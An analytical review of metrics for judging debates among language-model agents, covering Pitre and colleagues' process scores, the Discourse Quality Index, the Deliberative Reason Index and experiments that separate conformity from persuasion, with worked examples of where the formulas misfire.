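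Other measures can detect engagement by an agent that doesn't change its position. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026), a case study in which three agents make numerical forecasts, counts a peer reference when a message names another agent and contains the word "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". Agent 1 would get credit for writing "I disagree with Agent 3" and explaining why, but also for writing only "I agree with Agent 3". It would get no credit for answering an objection without naming another agent.

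### Responsiveness

Responsiveness depends on whether an agent moves towards the rest of the group. If m(a,t−1) is the other agents' average stance in the previous round, an agent earns credit in round t when

|x(a,t) − m(a,t−1)| < |x(a,t−1) − m(a,t−1)|.

To earn credit, an agent must move closer to the average of the others' earlier stances. Agent 3 earns credit because it moves from 3 points away from that average to 1 point away. Agent 2 moved towards Agent 1, perhaps for an excellent reason, but it earns no credit because its neutral stance already matched the average of its two peers, and any change takes it further away. A moderate between two equally extreme camps can therefore never earn credit for being persuaded by either.

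Pitre and colleagues give this condition but not the final formula that combines the credits. They say they weight changes for quality, and elsewhere describe the score as the percentage of updates that move closer to other agents. The example scores 1/3 if "updates" includes every chance to change, and 1/2 if it includes only actual changes. The first reading fits their debates on politics better, where average responsiveness was between 0.13 and 0.17. Under the second, averages that low would mean that most changes moved agents no closer to the group or had very poor justifications. Anyone who wants to reproduce the values would have to check which reading the paper's accompanying code uses.

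The condition depends on the direction in which an agent moves, whereas the criterion is about what caused the move. An agent at one end of the scale can only move inward, so any move it makes will usually be towards the others. If the three agents again chose their second stances at random, Agents 1 and 3 would each earn credit with probability 4/5 and Agent 2 never would. With all weights at 1, expected responsiveness would be 0.53 on the wider count, higher than the 0.33 of the real exchange.

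*Who Convinced Whom?* compares each agent's decision with that of an agent working alone with the same amount of computation, to isolate the effect of a peer's message. A debate's transcript doesn't include this self-reflection control, so a responsiveness score computed from the transcript can't replace it.

For multiple-choice questions, an agent earns credit if it switches to an answer that has more support among the other agents than its old answer had. This rule favours agents that follow the majority. Suppose four agents answer A and one answers B, and the lone agent offers a proof that convinces all four at once. If the evaluator counts support in the previous round, as with graded stances, each of the four has switched from an answer held by three peers to one held by a single peer, so none of them earns credit. If the lone agent had abandoned its proof and joined the majority, it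 would have earned credit. The rule thus gives agents no credit for correcting a mistaken majority, which is one of the main things a debate is supposed to make possible.

An evaluator with an answer key can check whether revisions correct errors or discard correct answers, as *Beyond Answer Sharing* does. *PEAR* (2026), a debate method in which a router decides which agents read one another's answers, reports a wrong-to-right rate, the share of updates that replace a wrong answer with the right one. Neither measure is available for the building ban, which has no answer key.

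### Influence asymmetry

To estimate influence, Pitre and colleagues credit an agent whenever a peer moves closer to the stance that agent held in the previous round. The credit equals the quality weight of the peer's message:

I(a) = the sum of q(b,t) over all peers b and rounds t where |x(b,t) − x(a,t−1)| < |x(b,t−1) − x(a,t−1)|

In the Miami example, Agents 2 and 3 both move closer to Agent 1's opening stance, so Agent 1 has an influence count of 2. Agent 3 also moves closer to Agent 2, which gives Agent 2 a count of 1. Nobody moves towards Agent 3. Dividing by the total gives shares of p = 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score then compares the entropy of these shares with its maximum, log A, which occurs when everyone has equal influence:

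Asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log A, where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

For multiple-choice questions, an agent receives credit when a peer adopts its previous answer. With natural logarithms, H(p) is 0.637 and log 3 is 1.099, so asymmetry is 1 − 0.637/1.099 = 0.42. An asymmetry of 0 means equal influence, and 1 means that one agent received all the credit.

*PEAR* also uses normalised entropy but leaves out the subtraction, so a score of 1 means uniform influence and a score near 0 means that one agent dominates. The same shares would score 0.58. *PEAR* takes its influence data from its router's records, while Pitre and colleagues have to infer theirs from the agents' movements.

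This inference can credit agents that persuaded no one. When Agent 3 moved from −2 to 0, Agents 1 and 2 both received a full point, although perhaps only one of them persuaded it. A dominant agent is even harder to detect when silent agents share its position. If three agents hold 2 and a fourth moves from −2 to 2, the three share the influence equally and asymmetry is only about 0.21, even if just one of them did the persuading.

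A group that correctly follows its one expert gets the same asymmetry score as a group dominated by one agent. Suppose Agent 1 has a reliable flood map and supports the ban at 2, while the other two agents start at −1. Both study the map and move to 2. Agent 1 has all the influence, so asymmetry is 1, as it would be if Agent 1 had bullied them into agreeing.

The quality weight can't help asymmetry distinguish the expert from the bully, because the formula divides each influence count by the total. If every weight in the Miami example fell from 1 to 0.2, engagement would fall from 1.0 to 0.2, but asymmetry would still be 0.42. Only differences between the weights affect asymmetry, sometimes oddly. If Agent 3 alone justified its move badly and got a weight of 0.2, the influence counts would be 1.2, 0.2 and 0, and asymmetry would rise to 0.63, making Agent 1 look more dominant because Agent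 3 had written a poor message.

If no agent moves, every count is zero and the shares are undefined. When only a few agents move, chance has a large effect. If three credits fall at random among three agents, the expected asymmetry is about 0.39, not far below the value in the example. In debates on politics, Pitre and colleagues found that the inverse score, 1 minus asymmetry, rose from 0.66 with three agents to 0.84 with seven. They interpret this as less domination in larger groups, but larger groups usually have more credits to count, which alone may explain part of the rise.

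### Balance

Balance is meant to reward disagreement that narrows gradually and to penalise sudden or erratic changes. Pitre and colleagues measure disagreement by σ(t), the standard deviation of the agents' stances in round t, or by the entropy of their answers on multiple-choice questions. From this they compute three quantities:

- C_total = σ(1) − σ(T), the fall in disagreement over the whole debate.
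- C_max, the largest fall between one round and the next.
- V, the number of times disagreement switches between falling and rising.

They then combine these quantities into one score:

Balance = (1 − C_max / (C_total + ε)) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

The small number ε prevents division by zero in the first fraction. If most of the convergence happens in a single round, C_max is close to C_total and the first factor is close to zero. If disagreement keeps switching between rising and falling, the second factor is small.

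The formula works as intended when a group converges evenly over five rounds. Each of the four steps then accounts for a quarter of the total, so balance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Other debates get surprising scores. The values below follow from the formula when ε is negligible, but Pitre and colleagues do not discuss these cases.

| Course of the debate | Standard deviation in rounds one to five | Balance |
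|---|---|---|
| Even convergence | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 |
| Sudden collapse in round two | 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Four rounds of argument, then agreement | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0 |
| Permanent deadlock | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Growing polarisation | 0.47, 0.82, 0.94, 1.25, 1.89 | 0.91 |

Deadlock gets the best score in the table because disagreement never falls, which makes C_max zero. Two agents that repeat "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" for five rounds therefore look better balanced than two that gradually find common ground.

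Polarisation scores well because C_total and C_max are both negative when disagreement grows in every round. C_max is then the smallest increase with a minus sign, so C_max/C_total is the smallest increase as a share of the total. With four steps this share can't exceed a quarter, so balance is at least 0.75. In the table's example, three agents start at 0, 0 and 1 and end at −2, 2 and 2.

Balance measures how abruptly a group agrees, not how early. A group that considers the evidence and objections for four rounds and agrees in the fifth scores 0, the same as a group whose disagreement collapsed at the first exchange, even though the first group's consensus was not premature. The agents' reasons don't affect the score either. A debate in which agents copy their peers a little more in each of five rounds scores 0.75.

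Small changes in stance can also push the score far outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the two deadlocked agents both soften their stances by one point in round two and return to them in round three. The standard deviations by round are then 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2. C_total is zero, C_max is 1, and with ε at 0.001 balance is about −666. One such debate would dominate an average over hundreds of debates. An evaluator who applies the formula needs to limit the score or treat these cases separately.

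Debates that end in round two have no score, because T − 2 is zero and the second factor becomes zero divided by zero. This is a serious gap, since Pitre and colleagues stop debates at consensus and a collapse in round two is the clearest case of what balance should detect. Such debates may also be common, since most groups in the experiments by Hu and colleagues described earlier had converged by the second round. Setting the second factor to 1 would give every two-round consensus a score of 0, even if an agent had pointed out a simple error and everyone had seen it immediately.

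Longer debates can also score higher. A group that converges without reversals can score at most 0.5 over three rounds, 0.67 over four and 0.75 over five. Average balance in the debates on politics was 0.12 for groups running on one model and 0.20 for groups mixing models. These low values could mean that most groups shifted in a single jump, that disagreement often reversed, or that the team counted two-round debates as 0.

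*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* uses a simpler measure that avoids some of these problems. It defines consensus formation as the fall in the variance of agents' forecasts from the first round to the last, divided by the first-round variance. The Miami example would score 0.75, deadlock 0, and growing polarisation less than 0. This ranks the outcomes sensibly for anyone who wants agreement, but it can't distinguish gradual convergence from collapse. The same study measures argument diversity by how few words the agents' messages have in common. This could detect agents repeating one another, but it may miss agents who make the same point in different words.

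### Stability and welfare

The outcome scores depend on a utility function u, which expresses how much an agent likes a result. The stability score is the fraction of agents for which

u(own final stance, others' final stances) ≥ u(any other stance, others' final stances).

Such agents could not do better by changing only their own stance. Welfare is the average change in utility from the first round to the last:

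Welfare = Σ (u(a,T) − u(a,1)) / A

Pitre and colleagues give no explicit utility function for questions of opinion. They prompt agents to report how happy or satisfied they are with the statement under discussion. The choice of function can reverse the result. Suppose each agent's utility in the Miami example is minus its distance from the average of the others' views. These distances fall from 3, 0 and 3 to 1.5, 0 and 1.5, so welfare is +1. If utility is instead minus the distance from an agent's own opening view, Agent 2 ends 1 point away and Agent 3 ends 2 points away, so welfare is −1.

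Stability is 1/3 under both assumptions because only one agent is content in each case. It is Agent 2 if agents want to be close to their peers, and Agent 1 if they value their opening views. To find out which agents are content, an evaluator would have to ask each one how satisfied it is with the final result and how satisfied it would be if it had taken any of the four other stances.

The definitions are clearer for multiple-choice questions. An agent is stable if its answer has at least as much support among its peers as any alternative, and its utility is the extent to which peers share its answer. If one answer is more popular than all the others, the agents that gave it are stable and the rest are not, because the rest would gain support by switching to it. If two or more answers tie for the lead, no agent is stable, because even an agent that gave a leading answer would have one more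 peer agreeing with it if it switched to another leading answer. Stability is therefore 0.6 in a group of five that splits three to two, and 0 in a group of four that splits evenly.

The stability score equals the share of agents that gave the most popular answer, or zero in a tie. Stability and welfare both measure agreement, and welfare rises when more pairs of agents end up with matching answers. A unanimous wrong answer gets a perfect stability score, even if every agent gave in to pressure.

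*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of sycophancy in debates, uses an answer key to separate agreement from correctness. It classifies a debate's state as unanimous and correct, unanimous and wrong, divided with at least one agent right, or divided with every agent wrong. It also records how often an agent abandons a correct answer while the group is divided. These measures would detect a unanimous mistake, which stability does not. But the study counts a debate as a collapse whenever a group with a correct agent fails to become unanimously correct, even if the right answer gained support.

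### Scoring the 20-40-50 groups

Pitre and colleagues use a version of the 20-40-50 example to explain what their scores should detect. They expect influence asymmetry, responsiveness and balance to flag the group that copies a confident agent, and the group that reasons without reaching consensus to score highly. The table shows the formulas applied to both groups, with all quality weights set to 1 and responsiveness averaged over every chance to change. The copying group stops at consensus in round two, while the other group keeps its answers of 20, 40 and 40 until round five.

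| | First group: all copy 20 | Second group: 20, 40, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Responsiveness | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Influence asymmetry | 1 | 1 |
| Balance | Undefined | 0 |
| Stability | 1 | 0.67 |
| Welfare | 1 | 0.33 |

Before any adjustment for argument quality, the copying group does at least as well as the second group on every score that exists for both groups. Two of its three agents changed their answers in a single round. In the second group, only Agent 3 changed its answer, and the formulas spread that one change over four rounds. Asymmetry is 1 in both groups because, in each group, every agent that changed its answer adopted the same agent's answer. The second group's balance is 0 because all of its convergence happened in round two.

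The judge's quality weights can correct some of this. The second group comes out ahead on engagement and responsiveness only if the judge gives the copied answers less than an eighth of the weight it gives Agent 3's message. That is plausible when the copying agents write only that Agent 1 gave the answer 20, but a language model will often write a fuller explanation, and the formulas would then favour the wrong group. Stability and welfare don't use quality weights, so the judge can't correct them, and lowering the weights of both copied answers would not change asymmetry.

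If the second group had stopped after round two, its engagement would have been 0.33, and the copied answers would have needed less than half of Agent 3's weight. The three more rounds lowered the group's engagement because no agent changed its answer, even though the agents may have tested that answer thoroughly.

### Limits the authors place on the scores

Pitre and colleagues call the scores "diagnostic tools, not guarantees", and intend each to detect a particular failure. They say that a wrong answer with high process scores may come from reasonable discussion of a hard question, that a right answer with low scores may be luck, and that welfare is not a signal of correctness. This is a good reply to the objection that a stable answer can be wrong, but not to the objection that stability fails to detect pressure, since that is the failure the stability score is meant to detect.

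Their main reply to the problem of the expert is to restrict non-domination to agents with complementary roles and equal standing. The restriction suits much of the Miami debate. No stakeholder is the expert on how much economic growth the city should give up for safety, so it would be worrying if one of them decided the result. But the debate also includes factual questions, such as how often the coast will flood, and some agents may know far more about these than others.

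Complementary roles can also create the inequality that the restriction is meant to exclude. In some of the multiple-choice debates, only the evidence reader has access to outside evidence or search tools. If it finds a document that settles the question, the other agents should follow it, and asymmetry will rise because the roles worked as planned. An evaluator could therefore read the exchange behind a high score before treating it as a fault, which is consistent with using the scores as diagnostics.

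The restriction to equal agents doesn't solve the problem with engagement, because equal agents can also be right from the start. Pitre and colleagues instruct agents answering multiple-choice questions to change their answers only when the debate persuades them. An agent that follows this instruction but meets no good argument adds nothing to engagement, just like an agent that no argument could persuade.

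## Tests of transcript scores against staged failures, human judges and correct answers

The oddities in these formulas would matter less if the scores still identified bad debates in practice. Pitre and colleagues tested the scores on debates with a staged fault, against human preferences, and on questions with known answers. The scores did well in all three tests, but the tests are easier to pass than they look.

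### Debates with a staged fault

Pitre and colleagues told GPT-4o agents to misbehave in one specific way while debating politics, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. They read the agents' successive answers to confirm that the fault had occurred, then calculated how much each score fell as a share of its normal value. The table uses 1 minus influence asymmetry, so that higher scores are better in every column.

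| Staged fault | Engagement | Responsiveness | Inverse asymmetry | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents refuse to change position | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Agents ignore one another | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Agents agree without evidence | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| One agent dictates | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Agents flip back and forth | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| The group settles early on one view | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

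Each of the four scores fell most under the fault it was meant to detect. If the scores measured only general quality, each fault would have lowered all four by similar amounts.

The result for agents that flip back and forth is good evidence that the quality weight works. Such agents keep changing position, which by itself raises engagement, so the score presumably fell because the LLM judge gave their messages low weights. The loss of 0.81 under dogmatism is less impressive because engagement averages changes of position, and the experimenters had told these agents not to change theirs.

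Two other figures in the dogmatism row are hard to reconcile with the published formulas. An agent that keeps its position can't move closer to the others, so responsiveness should have collapsed along with engagement, but it fell by only 18%. Balance should have risen, because the formula gives a deadlocked group the maximum score, but it fell by 22%. Perhaps many agents disobeyed their instructions, or the team's software handles these cases differently. Balance was also low to begin with. Groups running on one model averaged only 0.12 in the debates on politics, so a 76% loss would take such a group to about 0.03.

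A harder test would pair each fault with sound reasoning that resembles it. An agent that persuades everyone with decisive evidence can look like a dictator, and agents that answer every objection and rightly keep their positions can look dogmatic. The staged debates did not include such cases. They show that the scores respond to gross faults, but a low score in an ordinary debate still doesn't establish that something went wrong.

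### Agreement with human judges

To compare the scores with human judgments, the team drew 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 on politics. Three annotators read both transcripts in a pair, in random order and without knowing the models or the scores, and each chose the debate with the better deliberation. The majority choice counted as the human preference. Cohen's kappa for the annotators' agreement was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both debates in a pair were equally likely to be chosen, two annotators would have agreed about 87% of the time.

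Pitre and colleagues then counted how often the annotators preferred the debate with the higher score, leaving out ties. Guessing would be right half the time. The ranges below cover groups running on GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B or Gemini 1.5 Pro alone, and groups that mixed models.

| Measure | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 49–53% | 48–52% |
| Whether the group reached consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
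| LLM judge's overall score | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Stability | 59–64% | 60–64% |
| Agent utility | 62–66% | 59–65% |
| Engagement | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Balance | 66–73% | 64–71% |
| Responsiveness | 69–73% | 67–71% |
| Inverse asymmetry | 70–76% | 65–70% |
| Average of the four process scores | 72–75% | 70–74% |

With only 60 pairs, an agreement rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the pairs were split among the four model settings, each figure rests on only about 15 pairs, with a margin of about 22 points. Even so, the lead is probably real, because the average of the process scores beat the LLM judge in all eight comparisons, by 11 to 14 points.

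The average score's lead over the individual scores is much less certain. In city planning, inverse asymmetry alone did slightly better than the average, with 76% against 75% for GPT-4o and 74% against 73% for mixed groups. The sample is far too small to tell whether combining the scores helps.

The annotators' instructions are a bigger problem than the sample size. Pitre and colleagues asked them to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence of interaction, and to disregard whether they agreed with the final stance. Three of these four criteria are close to the names of the scores, so the result shows that the formulas roughly match what readers mean by these words. That is useful to know because the formulas use so little of the text. It doesn't show that people would prefer the same debates if asked which group's conclusion they would trust. The comparison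 with the LLM judge is also fair only if the judge received the same criteria.

### Agreement with correct answers

Correctness is a more independent standard. The team ran debates on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic and professional subjects, and correlated each score with whether the final answer was right, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.52 to 0.57 for the average of the process scores, depending on the models, 0.35 to 0.39 for the LLM judge, and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus.

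With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.67, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Question difficulty is a likelier explanation. When agents understand a question, they tend to answer correctly and justify their answers well, and good justifications raise several scores through the quality weight. A high score may therefore partly indicate an easy question. But the process scores did better than the judge's own overall score, which suggests that the formulas add some information.

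Among debates that began with a wrong majority, 74% of high-scoring ones ended with the right answer, compared with 40% of low-scoring ones. Part of this gap follows from how the scores work. Engagement counts changes of answer, and a group that starts out wrong can recover only if agents change their answers or the moderator overrules them. Groups that never changed their answers therefore had low engagement and almost no chance of recovering. Pitre and colleagues do not report how often high-scoring debates abandoned a right majority.

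The paper also doesn't give the number of debates behind the two percentages. If 30 of the 100 questions began with a wrong majority, split evenly between high-scoring and low-scoring debates, the 34-point gap would have a margin of error of about 33 points. However, the responsiveness formula gives agents no credit for switching from a popular answer to a less popular one, which some recoveries require, so a large gap in favour of high-scoring debates is more notable.

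Accuracy generally improved as scores rose from low to moderate values, but for several of the scores it then levelled off or fell. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents can update too much or respond too readily to their peers. Selecting or training agents for the highest possible scores could therefore make their answers less accurate.

All three models date from 2024 and are much weaker than 2026 models. The smallest, Qwen, scored lowest on every measure, so the typical values, and perhaps the correlations, may differ for current models.

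### Coding speech instead of positions

Political scientists widely use the Discourse Quality Index to judge discussion among people. It works differently, recording what speakers say and ignoring whether anyone changes position. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) derives the index from Habermas's account of argument and illustrates it with a debate in the British House of Commons.

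Coders divide a debate into speeches, counting each interruption as a separate speech. They use seven categories to code only the parts of each speech that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the decision should or should not be.

| Category | What coders record |
|---|---|
| Participation | Whether an interruption disturbs the speaker |
| Level of justification | How complete the reasons are, from 0 to 3 |
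| Content of justification | Whether the speaker appeals to group interests (0), neither (1) or the common good (2) |
| Respect for groups | Only negative remarks (0), none either way (1) or at least one positive remark (2) |
| Respect for demands | The same, for what others propose |
| Respect for counterarguments | How the speaker treats opponents' arguments |
| Constructive politics | Whether the speaker tries to find a solution acceptable to all |

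The level of justification depends on how well a speaker links a reason to a demand. An agent that writes only "the city should ban building on the coast" scores 0. If it adds a description of last year's flood but doesn't explain how the flood supports a ban, it scores 1. It scores 2 if it explains that a ban would keep new homes out of the flood zone, so the next storm would damage fewer homes. A second complete reason, such as lower spending on sea walls because there would be fewer buildings to protect, raises the score to 3. Coders do not check whether the reasons are true.

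Steenbergen and colleagues left out one of Habermas's conditions, that participants mean what they say, because coders can't observe a speaker's true preferences. They also treated the link between good discussion and good outcomes as an open question for research. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has not produced threshold values for high and low quality.

The index doesn't suit every debate among AI agents. In the Miami simulation, the agent for private industry receives a 0 for content when it argues from developers' interests, although its job is to represent them. Coders can also record an appeal to the common good in the same speech, but an agent that makes no such appeal gets a low score for playing its role.

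Language models now do much of the coding of discussion transcripts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used one to score discussions in 391 groups of three people. The model judged each relevant message three times, and the team averaged the results and added up the categories. Groups whose members had first reflected on the issue with a chatbot scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than groups that had watched an unrelated video. But the higher-scoring discussions were not the ones in which people changed their minds, because members who used the chatbot changed their opinions during that private reflection, while the others did so in the group discussion.

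*From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) used language models to write the coding instructions and another model as a judge to check the results on a large scale. The judge matched human labels on 82% of 50 test samples. Okuhara and Ito applied the index to AI dialogue in *From Argument to Deliberation* (2025).

### Groups that never changed their minds

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) directly tested what the index can detect in AI debates. They gave language models the profiles of Korean citizens and had them debate policy questions with two possible positions, such as whether environmental policy should rely on stricter penalties or on voluntary efforts. Each group had six agents, three on each side, who read the whole transcript and spoke once in each of three rounds. Before the debate and after each round, a private survey asked every agent which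 position it was closer to, and the answers never entered the discussion.

In the live groups, nothing in the prompt reminded agents of their opening position. In the frozen groups, the first prompt stated the agent's side in one line, or the agent argued for its side in an opening statement. These small changes stopped all movement in the groups the team scored, which ran on GPT-6-sol. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored ten live and thirty frozen groups on three indicators from the index and on reciprocity, which is whether a speaker responds to a specific earlier point.

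| | Live groups | Frozen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that changed sides | 47% | 0% |
| Justification (0–3) | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Agents that gave reasons for both sides | 61% | 86% |

The frozen groups did at least as well as the live groups on everything except appeals to the common good. They may have scored much higher on respect because their agents face opponents who never yield, so there is always a counterargument to acknowledge, whereas a live group that drifts to one side soon has few opponents left.

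Some of these scores are unreliable. On a larger set of debates, the two judges agreed reasonably well about respect and reciprocity, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.71, but poorly about justification, at 0.27. Two of the researchers independently coded 105 turns and agreed no better, at 0.64 for respect and 0.19 for justification. GPT-6-sol also rated the justification in its own debates at 2.75, while the other two models rated it at 1.95. The small difference in justification between live and frozen groups therefore means little, but the difference in respect is large, and respect is one of the more reliably scored codes.

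A group can score well without changing its mind, which isn't necessarily a flaw in the index. People who exchange good reasons and still disagree have deliberated properly by Habermas's standard. The problem is that the index didn't show why the frozen groups held firm. Nearly half the agents changed sides when the prompt didn't restate their position, so that one line of text affected them more than anything their opponents said.

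The live groups did not show much open-mindedness either. Jang and colleagues reran the debates as monologues in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. Across six models, agents changed sides in 39–44% of cases, compared with 41–50% in the real debates. For five of the six models, the average final split between the two positions was almost the same as in the real debates. The judges rated the monologues slightly higher than the debates on justification (2.15 against 1.95), common good and respect. Peers did influence individual groups somewhat, mostly on the one question that divided the agents from the start, but a good score on the index was not evidence of that influence.

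### Measuring whether a group shares its reasoning

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues more generally against judging AI groups by the quality of their talk. Agents can be respectful, give reasons and answer one another without combining those reasons into a common understanding of the problem. He argues that this understanding is the purpose of deliberation on contested questions. People who have it may still disagree about what to do, but they can see how their disagreement follows from their different concerns.

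He measures it with the Deliberative Reason Index, which the political scientists Simon Niemeyer, Francesco Veri and colleagues developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about the issue, and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, an analyst calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate. If a group understands an issue in the same way, people with similar concerns should favour similar policies and people with opposed concerns should favour different ones, so the gap between the two correlations should be small for every pair. The figures for three residents discussing the coast might be as follows.

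| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A and C | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| B and C | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The index is 1 minus twice the average gap:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6

A and C disagree about nearly everything, but they lower the index no more than A and B do, because their policy preferences differ about as much as their concerns. The Belgian regions that supported a common currency for incompatible reasons would score low, because their preferences match perfectly and their reasons don't. If their reasons are unrelated, every gap is 1 and the index is −1. Flechtner gives −1 as the lowest possible value, although the formula as printed could fall to −3.

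Identical agents get a perfect score of 1 without any discussion, because both correlations are 1 for every pair. Flechtner therefore also measures diversity, as the average distance between participants' survey answers. He regards good procedure, diversity and a gain in shared reasoning as necessary for deliberation, but doesn't claim that together they are sufficient.

The main evidence comes from 1,980 runs with five agents each. The runs cover 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, 11 combinations of models and three treatments, with five runs for each set of conditions. In one treatment, agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between. In the other two, they discussed the topic for two rounds after either a basic prompt or one that spelled out deliberative norms, such as giving reasons and not seeking premature consensus.

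Flechtner measured procedure with AQuA, software trained on human coding to automate the Discourse Quality Index. The AI groups averaged 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 average for people in a European deliberative poll. The other two measures compare the AI groups with 407 members of the 12 assemblies.

| | AI groups, detailed prompt | Human assemblies |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the Deliberative Reason Index | +0.029 | +0.099 |
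| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Diversity after discussion | 6.8 | 17.6 |

Shared reasoning improved about 30% as much in the AI groups as in the human ones. The largest gain, about 0.24, came on a concrete local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Shared reasoning declined on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The agents started about a third as diverse as people did and moved slightly apart, while people moved closer together. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated different parts of a view they already shared.

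The low diversity is the best-supported of these findings. The difference in shared reasoning is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the human gain, 0.026 to 0.196, just includes the AI groups' 0.029. The design may also have discouraged the agents from changing their answers, since the second survey's prompt reprinted each agent's earlier ratings and rankings before asking for an update. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, a single line restating an agent's position stopped most agents from changing it.

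Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 debates to test whether more varied agents would do better, using personas built from the survey answers of real assembly members. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, partly because each of the five personas counted equally even when it represented a single unusual participant. Shared reasoning still did not improve. The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas people had converged more on policies. Flechtner infers that the agents adjust their reasons to fit their preferences. That may be so, but the same figures would result if agents conceded points in discussion without changing their rankings to match.

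### Which objections apply to scores based on changes of position

Pitre and colleagues did not include the Discourse Quality Index among the measures they compared with human preferences, so there is no direct comparison of the two approaches. Their scores do avoid the index's most obvious problem, since a group in which no agent changes position scores 0 on both engagement and responsiveness. However, a deadlocked group scores well on balance, so an evaluator who averaged the four scores could miss some of what engagement alone would show.

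The sealed monologues are a more serious problem. Engagement counts an agent's change of mind whether or not the agent has read anything by its peers. Responsiveness is supposed to exclude such changes by checking whether the agent moved towards the group, but in an evenly split group of six, this check can't exclude any switch in the first round. Each agent has three peers on the other side and only two on its own, so any agent that switches moves towards the majority of its peers. An agent that had read nothing from the others would get the same credit as one persuaded by a good argument. The quality weight wouldn't help either, since the judges found the monologues at least as well justified as the debates.

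The poor agreement about justification is also a concern for the three scores that use the quality weight. Pitre and colleagues use a different scale from Jang and colleagues, so judges might agree better about their weights. But two capable models and two trained researchers could hardly agree on a similar question, so anyone who relies on the weights should first compare several judges on the same messages.

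Flechtner's main objection applies in full. None of the four scores records the considerations behind a position, so two groups whose positions move in the same way and whose messages are equally polished receive the same scores, even if only one group has reached a common understanding. His point about diversity applies to balance, which depends on how evenly disagreement narrows, not on how much there was at the start. If every agent's views were a third as far from the group's average, the group's balance would be the same.

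## Experiments that separate conformity from persuasion

The sealed monologues of the simulated Korean citizens were one kind of self-reflection control. In a stricter version, the same agent starts from the same first answer and reconsiders it alone. On questions with an answer key, the experimenter can then count corrections and new errors separately.

### One first answer, three ways to reconsider

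Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro separately. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these had complete data, which gives 5,200 cases of one agent facing one question. In each case the agent then answered again under three conditions, in separate calls that all started from its first answer:

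- Self-reflection: the prompt repeats the question and the agent's own answer, and asks it to reconsider.
- Answers only: the prompt also lists the answers of the four other agents.
- Full reasoning: the prompt lists the four answers and the reasoning behind each.

The prompts include no information about majorities or the peers' reliability. Suppose an agent in the 20-40-50 example first answers 50. If it changes its answer when it reconsiders alone, Hao and colleagues classify the case as instability, whatever the agent does in the other two conditions. If it keeps 50 when alone but switches to 20 after seeing that a peer answered 20, they call this strict conformity. If it keeps 50 in both conditions and switches to 40 only after reading a peer's reasoning, they call it reasoning-only adoption.

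| Pattern | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes when alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only adoption | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Never changes | 1,687 | | | |
| Other | 143 | | | |

The agent changed its answer in 37% of cases with no peer present. In the 3,277 cases where it kept its answer when alone, it adopted a peer's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the peers' answers. The agent changed its answer in 2,436 cases in the answers-only condition, and in 55% of those it also changed when alone, though not always to the same answer. Without the no-peer control, an evaluator might have attributed all 2,436 changes to peers.

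Strict conformity corrected slightly more answers here than it made wrong, 349 against 295, and in the other 316 cases the agent replaced one wrong answer with another. Reasoning-only adoption produced 146 corrections and 166 new errors, so the agents that switched only after seeing reasoning did not choose any better. They are an unusual group, however, because the experiment had already excluded every agent that switched after seeing answers alone.

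### How much of this is chance

GPT-4o's answers vary between identical calls, even at the setting meant to make them most repeatable. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Hao and colleagues found that two identical calls gave different answers 22% of the time. The model also changed more of its answers when asked to reconsider (16.7%) than when asked to answer again (8.8%). Part of the 37% may therefore be a reaction to the word "reconsider".

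Random variation can also look like conformity. An agent may change its answer by chance from one call to the next, and because its peers are copies of the same model, the new answer will often match one of theirs.

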